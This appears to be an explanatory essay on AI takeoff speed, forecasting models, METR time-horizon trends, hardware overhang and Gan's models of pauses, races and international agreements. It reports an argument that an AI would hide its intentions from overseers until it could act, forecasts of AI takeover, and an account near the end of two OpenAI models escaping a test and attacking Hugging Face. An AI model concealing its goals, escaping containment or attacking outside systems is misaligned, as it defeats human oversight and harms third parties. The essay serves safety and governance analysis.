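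Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or more. His equation for the rate of improvement allows all three. One of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, was that an AI with human-level understanding could quickly read the whole internet or move to much more hardware. Critics replied that developers would already have used both on the way to human level. Language models since then support the critics, because they learn from much of the internet while still making elementary mistakes.

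Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so nobody can say when it has doubled, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A slow takeoff in this sense would therefore give people at least four years of obvious upheaval.

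Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, tracks the share of human cognitive tasks that AI could perform, weighted by their economic value. Each task becomes automatable at a certain level of "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Automating some tasks frees people to work on the rest, which speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so AI can automate the next tasks sooner. The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit overall progress, but less so as their number falls.

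Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of these tasks to when it could do all of them. He thought there was about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and about a 10% chance that it would take less than three months. His best guess was that the last tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20%. To cover that gap in three years, effective compute would have to double about 13 times, or once every 2.7 months.

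### A series that ends within five years

Suppose that some capability takes 12 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 0.8 of the time of the last. The whole series then adds up to

$$12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 0.8} = 60 \text{ months}$$

The formula fits an infinite number of doublings into five years. No real technology could do that, so the pattern would have to break before the 60th month. The table shows how much time is left after each doubling.

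| Doublings completed | Capability compared with the start | Months elapsed | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 4 times | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 16 times | 35.4 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 64 times | 44.3 | 15.7 |
| 7 | 128 times | 47.4 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 256 times | 49.9 | 10.1 |
| 9 | 512 times | 51.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 53.6 | 6.4 |
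| 20 | about a million times | 59.3 | 0.7 |

Nearly halfway through the takeoff, capability has grown only eightfold. If governments need two years to agree on a control and put it into effect, they have to start by the fourth doubling. If they wait until the systems are a thousand times more capable than at the start, they have about six months left.

People who knew the ratio could work out the end date after a single doubling. The difficulty is that the early doublings hardly reveal it:

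| Each doubling takes | Length of the second doubling | Time left after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 of the last | 8.4 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 of the last | 9.6 months | 38 months |
| 0.9 of the last | 10.8 months | 8 years |
| 0.95 of the last | 11.4 months | 18 years |
| as long as the last | 12 months | no end |

An observer who measured the second doubling as 10.8 months when it was really 9.6 would expect eight years instead of about three. The ratio could also change, for instance if developers ran short of chips or found a better training method.

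### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will reach several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

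In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, they expected progress to be even slower, because computing and research staff would grow more slowly.

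The later model depends heavily on one assumption. It originally estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by using the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete, as measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move the estimated arrival from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, so it plays much the same role as the 0.8 in the example above.

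Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that people disagree strongly about this parameter. They also pointed out that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be. In August 2026 they added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

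#### The revision of November 2026

Three months later the forecasts changed abruptly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

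Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. That is close to what a doubled pace implies if the causes multiply, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. By the same calculation, METR's range would put AI's contribution anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4 times. They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

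| Method | Arrival | Months after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | 3 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 8 to 10 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each benchmark point brings | July or December 2027 | 8 to 13 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated, continued | Late 2027 | About 12 |
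| Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, continued | Mid-2028 | About 19 |

Only the full model includes the further speed-up that more automation would bring. It also gives the earliest date, partly because the runs it keeps usually start with more capable AI. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If both milestones came in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

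In August, even the most aggressive version of the old model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. A model that was so wrong about the next three months is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. But the error also shows how quickly a forecast of many years can shrink to one year, which matters more to anyone planning to wait for clearer signs.

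#### Faster progress and a self-sustaining fast phase

Early automation does not necessarily mean that progress keeps accelerating. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (November 2026) treats the two separately and divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, that labour produces more effective research, and that research improves the AI further. If the loop is strong enough while computing power stays fixed, each round is quicker than the last. A weaker loop speeds up progress for a time, but progress does not keep accelerating.

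Davidson thought the evidence for the first step had become much stronger, because a moderate improvement in the models had greatly increased the labour they supplied. He was less sure about the second step, because researchers need computing power for experiments. An AI that suggests a hundred good ideas a day is of limited use if the company can test only ten. Progress had already roughly doubled in speed without hitting this limit, which rules out the strictest version of the objection, but the limit could appear later. On the third step, some of the recent acceleration may have come from improvements that were easier to make, such as those from reinforcement learning, in which the AI trains by practising tasks and receiving a score.

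He concluded that an accelerating loop might or might not occur. Even without one, he expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubted that people could cope with that pace.

### Whether large effects would come first

A short slow phase could still leave time for control if its effects were obvious. Christiano argued that they would be, because before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that should be nearly as useful. Companies and armies would use it, so the world would change a great deal before superintelligence arrived.

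Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor can exist without a proportionate effect. An almost critical pile existed an hour before Fermi's first reactor ran, but it produced hardly any energy. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI destroyed humanity within seconds. He expected rules and habits to delay most of the visible benefits of AI. For example, an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because testing and approval take most of the time.

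He also thought that smooth progress in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would have a reason to wait, because people would probably catch it if it acted, but that reason would disappear once it could hide all of them. Until then, observers would see a well-behaved system.

Part of the dispute is about human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky thought this showed that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once, whatever the designer was aiming for. Christiano answered that evolution never selected for the kind of usefulness that gives humans this effect, whereas AI developers try to increase it at every step, so it should rise more smoothly in AI.

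Others argue that people could lose control before output accelerates, even if progress is gradual. AI-driven growth needs new factories, customers and permits, while seizing power may need much less. European states dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world output did not start rising rapidly until well into the next two centuries. New technologies can slow growth at first, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit, as they did with the steam engine and the electric motor. Christiano replied that AI products would reach users within months, fast enough to affect the economy before much better systems replaced them.

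The events of 2026 fit none of these positions perfectly. AI has had conspicuous effects before superintelligence, as Christiano expected. But if METR is right, AI research at Anthropic has doubled in speed, while world output is not close to doubling in four years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, possibly leading to an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, people would lose control long before world output could grow enough to meet his test for a slow takeoff.

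A better signal would be the speed of AI research itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, consider this the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. The companies are best placed to measure it, but they have commercial reasons not to share what they find, which leaves outsiders with a warning sign they cannot properly check. In METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

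### From software to factories

The models discussed so far mostly concern intellectual work, but a nanofactory has to be physically built. In 2025 Davidson and Rose Hadshar addressed the link between intellectual work and physical production for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expected a three-stage "industrial explosion" to follow the automation of intellectual work.

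AI would first direct human workers and reorganise production around their new skills. Davidson and Hadshar thought this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories run entirely by AI could double the number of robots and factories in about a year. Nanotechnology would come last and shorten the doubling time much further.

This order gives people far more to see than a fabricator growing in a laboratory. If robot factories double every year and governments notice them when they make up 1% of world industry, the factories would take another six to seven years to match the rest of industry. If governments notice only at 10%, that would take a little over three years.

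The doubling time would probably fall below a year as builders learned from experience. If it followed the 0.8 series, it would reach 15 hours, the figure for Phoenix's nanofactory, after 28 or 29 doublings, when industry would be several hundred million times larger. But the sunlight reaching the Earth carries only several thousand times as much power as people now use. That is enough for about 13 doublings from today's level, after which each doubling would still take nearly three weeks. On these assumptions, larger robot factories could not become as fast as a nanofactory through experience alone and would have to make a different kind of machine.

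Some critics doubt that the robots would spread so quickly, since new mines, power lines and factories need land and permission as well as labour. Doubling every year would also require the robots and factories to produce almost everything needed to make more of themselves, including chips. Yudkowsky instead thinks a sufficiently capable AI could go straight to nanotechnology, so the years of visible robot factories might never happen.

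#### Slow tests in the physical world

A superintelligent AI that went straight to nanotechnology would need a great deal of new experimental knowledge. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that acquiring it would take too long for a fast catastrophe. In a fast catastrophe, the AI must already have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, and then quickly use it to gain control over something dangerous. An AI that has to invent physical technology must run experiments, and greater intelligence does not make a chemical reaction or a machine test finish sooner.

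Luuk tested the argument in a simulation. An agent looks for improvements by choosing hypotheses and testing them. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a share *q* of the hypotheses are good, its chance of choosing a good one is β + (1 − β)*q*. A more intelligent agent therefore finds the next improvement faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

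$$\frac{\beta_{\text{high}} + (1-\beta_{\text{high}})\,q}{\beta_{\text{low}} + (1-\beta_{\text{low}})\,q}$$

An agent with a β of 0.9 is 4.8 times faster than a less intelligent agent with a β of 0.1 when a tenth of the hypotheses are good. This factor approaches a limit of nine as good hypotheses become rarer. When nearly all hypotheses are good, intelligence hardly helps, because random choices usually succeed too.

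Luuk sees a dilemma for believers in a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is difficult, and in the physical world a difficult search means many slow tests. In the simulation, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

That gap comes almost entirely from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. The agent also chooses one hypothesis at a time, while a protein laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. The ceiling of nine follows from treating intelligence only as skill in choosing among given hypotheses. A very capable researcher might design one experiment that settles ten questions, or find a simulation accurate enough to replace some of the tests. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical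 model of real AI systems and leaves out the reuse of earlier results.

Despite these objections, the basic argument holds where tests are slow and hard to run in parallel, as they are today for mechanosynthesis on the hard route. In the earlier example of Hall's series, one day of debugging per machine stretched the fast phase to a month, longer than the couple of weeks that Luuk counts as fast.

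The argument is much weaker in digital domains, as Luuk accepts. AI research consists largely of software experiments, which can run quickly and in parallel, though the biggest training runs still take a long time. A software takeoff could therefore finish while nanotechnology was still in its slow phase. In principle, people would then still have years to control nanofactories, but an AI that had already escaped their control might decide how those years were used.

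### What METR's trend shows

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measurement of the slow phase in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI is predicted to succeed half the time. An AI with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the AI does not necessarily work for an hour itself.

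METR (2026) found in its original data that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

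If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months. If each doubling instead takes 80% as long as the one before, it would get there in 11 months, and the whole series of doublings would end about 14 months from now.

| If each doubling takes | Horizon of one working year | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 22 months | never |
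| 0.9 of the last | 16 months | 32 months |
| 0.8 of the last | 11 months | 14 months |

The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is consistent with each doubling taking less time than the last, but also with a single change to a faster steady trend. Reinforcement learning could have caused such a change, since it works best on tasks with checkable answers. METR has also changed its set of tasks, and it found earlier that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes.

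#### How far to trust the measurement

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only a little over four months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish them faster.

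METR's data is weakest for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. The November update added longer tasks, but its title says that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Equal multiples of human time also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could make some of the earlier progress look faster than it was, but it does not explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon had already passed that range.

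Benchmark performance may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. His comparison converts general benchmark scores into time horizons, which may account for part of the gap.

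METR's results show a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends on choosing good problems, weak judgement could keep people essential to it long after AI can write all the code.

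#### Comparing the trend with the models

METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete gives Bostrom's equation a unit for capability, but a steady doubling time is not enough to estimate effort and recalcitrance (the difficulty of further improvement) separately. Effort and difficulty could both be rising, or AI could be supplying more of the effort while people supply less. Christiano's test requires data on world output, and Davidson's 2023 model requires the share of tasks that AI can do, but METR measures neither. The AI Futures Project first relied mainly on the trend to forecast when the Automated Coder milestone would be reached, and later added other methods.

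METR's trend is therefore good evidence that AI is improving very quickly at software tasks with checkable answers. If the seven-month doubling time had held since early 2025, the horizon would now be about seven hours instead of 27. The trend is not direct evidence about physical work. It also does not show that AI has begun to drive its own growth, because more computing power, better training methods or larger research teams could produce the same curve. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more relevant to that question, but it covers only one company and has wide uncertainty.

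A doubling time that kept falling while computing power grew no faster would be much stronger evidence of a fast phase, but it would take time to recognise. If each doubling took 0.8 times as long as the one before, the next three would take seven months, compared with almost 11 at the current pace. By the time METR had measured them, only about seven months of the series would be left.

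## What makes the early period of AI usable for control

With seven months left, a company could still halt its training runs, but a legislature could hardly write a law and put it into effect. Time before the fast phase helps only if people use it to build safer systems or set enforceable limits. Some people in the AI industry have argued that slowing down early would make the fast phase faster.

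### The hardware-overhang argument

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path was to reach human-level AI soon and then move slowly to more powerful systems. If developers wait, the world's stock of chips keeps growing, and capability jumps when someone finds the right methods and runs them on all that hardware at once. Writers on AI call this accumulated capacity a hardware overhang. Untested nanofactory designs might pile up in a similar way under a ban on building.

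The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the best case for Altman's view, although neither of its two authors fully accepted it. The case has four premises:

- Gradual progress is safer than a jump, because regulators can keep up and each generation of AI can help researchers make the next one safe.
- An early start makes gradual progress more likely, because there is less spare hardware and only a few companies, all of them Western, have to coordinate.
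- A month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments usually respond to what they have already seen.
- People can manage the remaining danger, for example by slowing down once tests reveal it.

Readers of the essay disputed several of these points. One objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can bring the start forward without making the rest slower. Another thought chip factories would be easier to restrain than software because they rely on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so governments could slow AI down without letting hardware pile up. The argument also gives OpenAI a reason not to expand the supply of chips, though Altman later tried to expand it.

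The premise about coordination has become less plausible. The AI Futures Project now estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so an agreement among a few Western companies would no longer be enough.

Another objection is that hardware does accumulate, but that this may not matter much. One reader guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three months later, which would be worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable.

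### The overhang in Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model in which this trade can be calculated. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an AI company divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder, when AI can do all the software engineering, to 1 at AI that outperforms the top experts. It rises at the rate

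$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

*K* is the company's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold during the takeoff because better AI speeds up the work. If the company uses half of its compute for capability research, it finishes the climb in 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half and three for the second.

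The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so it is an assumption of the model and not a result. But the equation shows what happens if the company pauses at the start while its compute keeps growing:

| Length of pause | Takeoff afterwards, with half of compute in research | Total time | Research share that keeps the takeoff at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | 50% |
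| 6 months | 14.4 months | 20.4 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 3.1% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 0.8% |

A six-month pause shortens the takeoff by 3.6 months, which is close to the reader's guess. The pause gains time overall, but it does harm if a month during the takeoff is worth more than about 1.7 times a month before it. Another reader of the essay thought the factor was ten for AI safety research.

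The last column shows that after a year's pause, the company could still follow its original 18-month path by using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The extra hardware speeds up the takeoff only if the company uses it for capability research, so the overhang is partly an enforcement problem. The model also assumes that compute grows as fast during a pause as before it. If investors expected a long pause, they might buy fewer chips, which would make the overhang smaller.

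### What a pause changes

Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in operation, so it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from creating a stronger model that may behave in unknown ways, so it builds up with every gain in capability. Gan compares them to the risks of a mountain climb, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch of the ascent. Together they give the rate at which people lose control of AI irreversibly:

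$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down without learning anything increases the total risk, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Safety research reduces both hazards. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model.

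The effect of a pause therefore depends almost entirely on what people do during it. The table applies Gan's numbers to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, assuming that the company then holds back its research and follows the original 18-month path.

| During the pause | Speed of safety learning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 75% |
| Nobody learns anything | None | 76% |
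| All compute serves customers | Half the usual speed | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | Usual speed | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the compute from capability research | 2.2 times the usual speed | 15% |

Gan assumes that companies learn something from watching the models they have already deployed, so even a pause spent serving customers helps. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so eleven times as much only about doubles the speed of learning.

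The 75% and the 40% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not forecasts, and Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that reproduces them. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. The median AI researcher in surveys gave 5 to 10%, and a forecasting group gave 25% for an AI takeover by 2100.

The most important assumption is that knowledge gained from weak models protects people from strong ones. If only half of what the company learned during the pause still applied later, the 15% in the last row would become 37%, and if only a quarter applied, it would become 55%. Supporters of the overhang argument expect little to carry over, which is why they value time during the takeoff so highly. Better evidence on how much carries over would do more to settle the dispute than better estimates of hardware growth.

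### Limits on danger and limits on delay

Governments would probably want to limit both the danger and the delay. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader could delay for about a year without falling behind.

Gan calculates when the two promises conflict. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times a cap close to the one proposed. To meet the cap, the company would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times. With all of its compute in safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The company would have 30 months, 18 of takeoff and 12 of delay, so the two promises look compatible.

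But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule lets the company keep both promises. Gan finds one schedule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year entirely on safety, then resumes the original path with an eighth of its compute and spends the rest on more safety research. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

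A careful company can therefore use the hardware that accumulates during a pause to continue safety research while capability catches up.

### Companies that race

A company that expects its competitors to keep going has less reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would ruin all three. They go through the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

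Because Gan set the strength of the competition to make the racing companies take 18 months, only the figures for the common rule are results. The rule would also have to be extreme. Cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of compute delays the end of the takeoff by only four months, because compute keeps growing. To reach 69 months, the companies would have to cut it to about 0.06%.

One company's restraint achieves much less, because its competitors slow down less than it does. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, although the audits might reduce the danger in other ways.

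### Why an agreement between countries runs out

Even a rule that bound every company in one country would leave foreign competitors free. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival country starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, but it runs out of these as the gap closes. So if the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Under the 0.06% rule, the rival would overtake the leader in less than 14 months.

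A badly timed domestic rule can make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% if both countries race. A monthly risk cap in the leading country raises the chance to 97%, because the cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when both countries have very capable AI and the rival has no cap. Fixed shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety lower the chance to 41%, because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

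A pause in both countries does better. If safety research continues, a 12-month pause reduces the risk from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If it does not, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

The pause also becomes harder to keep. Both countries' compute keeps growing, so a rival that started cheating later would catch up faster, even though the visible gap had not changed. Catching up would take 12 months if the rival started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and respond.

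Gan works out how much time is enough from what each country stands to gain. On an arbitrary scale, a race is worth 1.0 to each country, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of this is at least

$$1 - \frac{2.5 - 1.0}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 32\%$$

As the time to respond shrinks, it takes more monitoring to keep the chance at 32%. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is its whole gain from the pause. With Gan's assumed price, the money runs out when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months, and this happens 18.9 months into the pause. Other assumptions move the date a long way:

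| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| A country needs one month to restart after a breach | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

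The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040, would need an agreement that lasts five years. In Gan's example, the countries would have to find cheaper monitoring, raise the value of cooperating, or slow the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing, the time to respond would not shrink.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values used to calculate the date of 18.9 months. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same model, a rival that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first matters, the leader has much less to fear from this kind of cheating.

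When Gan replaces the mild risks in the example with the scenario's 80% risk, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so it has its own controllability window. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach, and the rival knows this. By month 6.1, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable.

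### Whether compute is still a control point

AI developers depend on chips much as a factory that can almost copy itself depends on the parts it can't make. Chips come from few suppliers and inspectors can count them, so most proposed agreements rely on tracking them. This control weakens if developers need fewer chips for the same result, just as smuggling gets easier when a factory has to import only a thousandth of its parts.

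In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than the 10^26 training operations that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The law still covers a developer that has trained a larger model.

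The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that this was bad news for agreements that verify compute. Plan A would make research public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every data centre large enough to use it. If a much smaller data centre is enough, a hidden project could use the published methods. A reply pointed out that Kaplan had written "most" models, so the strongest ones may have taken more. That makes the problem less urgent, but each further gain in efficiency would still reduce the hardware a hidden project needs.

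Caps on compute might slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that caps alone would probably not slow this search dramatically. They might do so only if they were 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

Newer evidence suggests that experiments are a serious bottleneck. METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to achieve this. Much of that gain is lost because ideas have to wait for experiments and new ideas get harder to find.

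Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, went further. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute as well. Allowing for this reduces AI's own share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Karthik Tadepalli used a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

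where *L* is research labour and *C* is the compute for research. If both grow tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. If only labour grows tenfold, progress is 3.5 times as fast. A limit on research compute would therefore remove much of the gain from automated researchers without stopping it.

Some algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A hidden project with little hardware would gain less from such methods. But Davidson thinks they would do little to stop self-reinforcing progress at a leading company, which already has the hardware.

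A slower supply of chips could add years to the early period, unless software alone drives the takeoff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used OpenAI's spending forecasts to estimate that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. METR's trend has since sped up, and if it continues, public models will reach that level in about September 2027. The 2025 estimate explicitly excluded a takeoff driven by software alone, which now looks more likely.

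A limit on the size of single training runs is therefore weaker than it seemed a few years ago. A limit on a company's total research compute is more promising, but inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee that work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its figures.

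### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material for completing the test. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as background to OpenAI's decision, announced on 18 August, to pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

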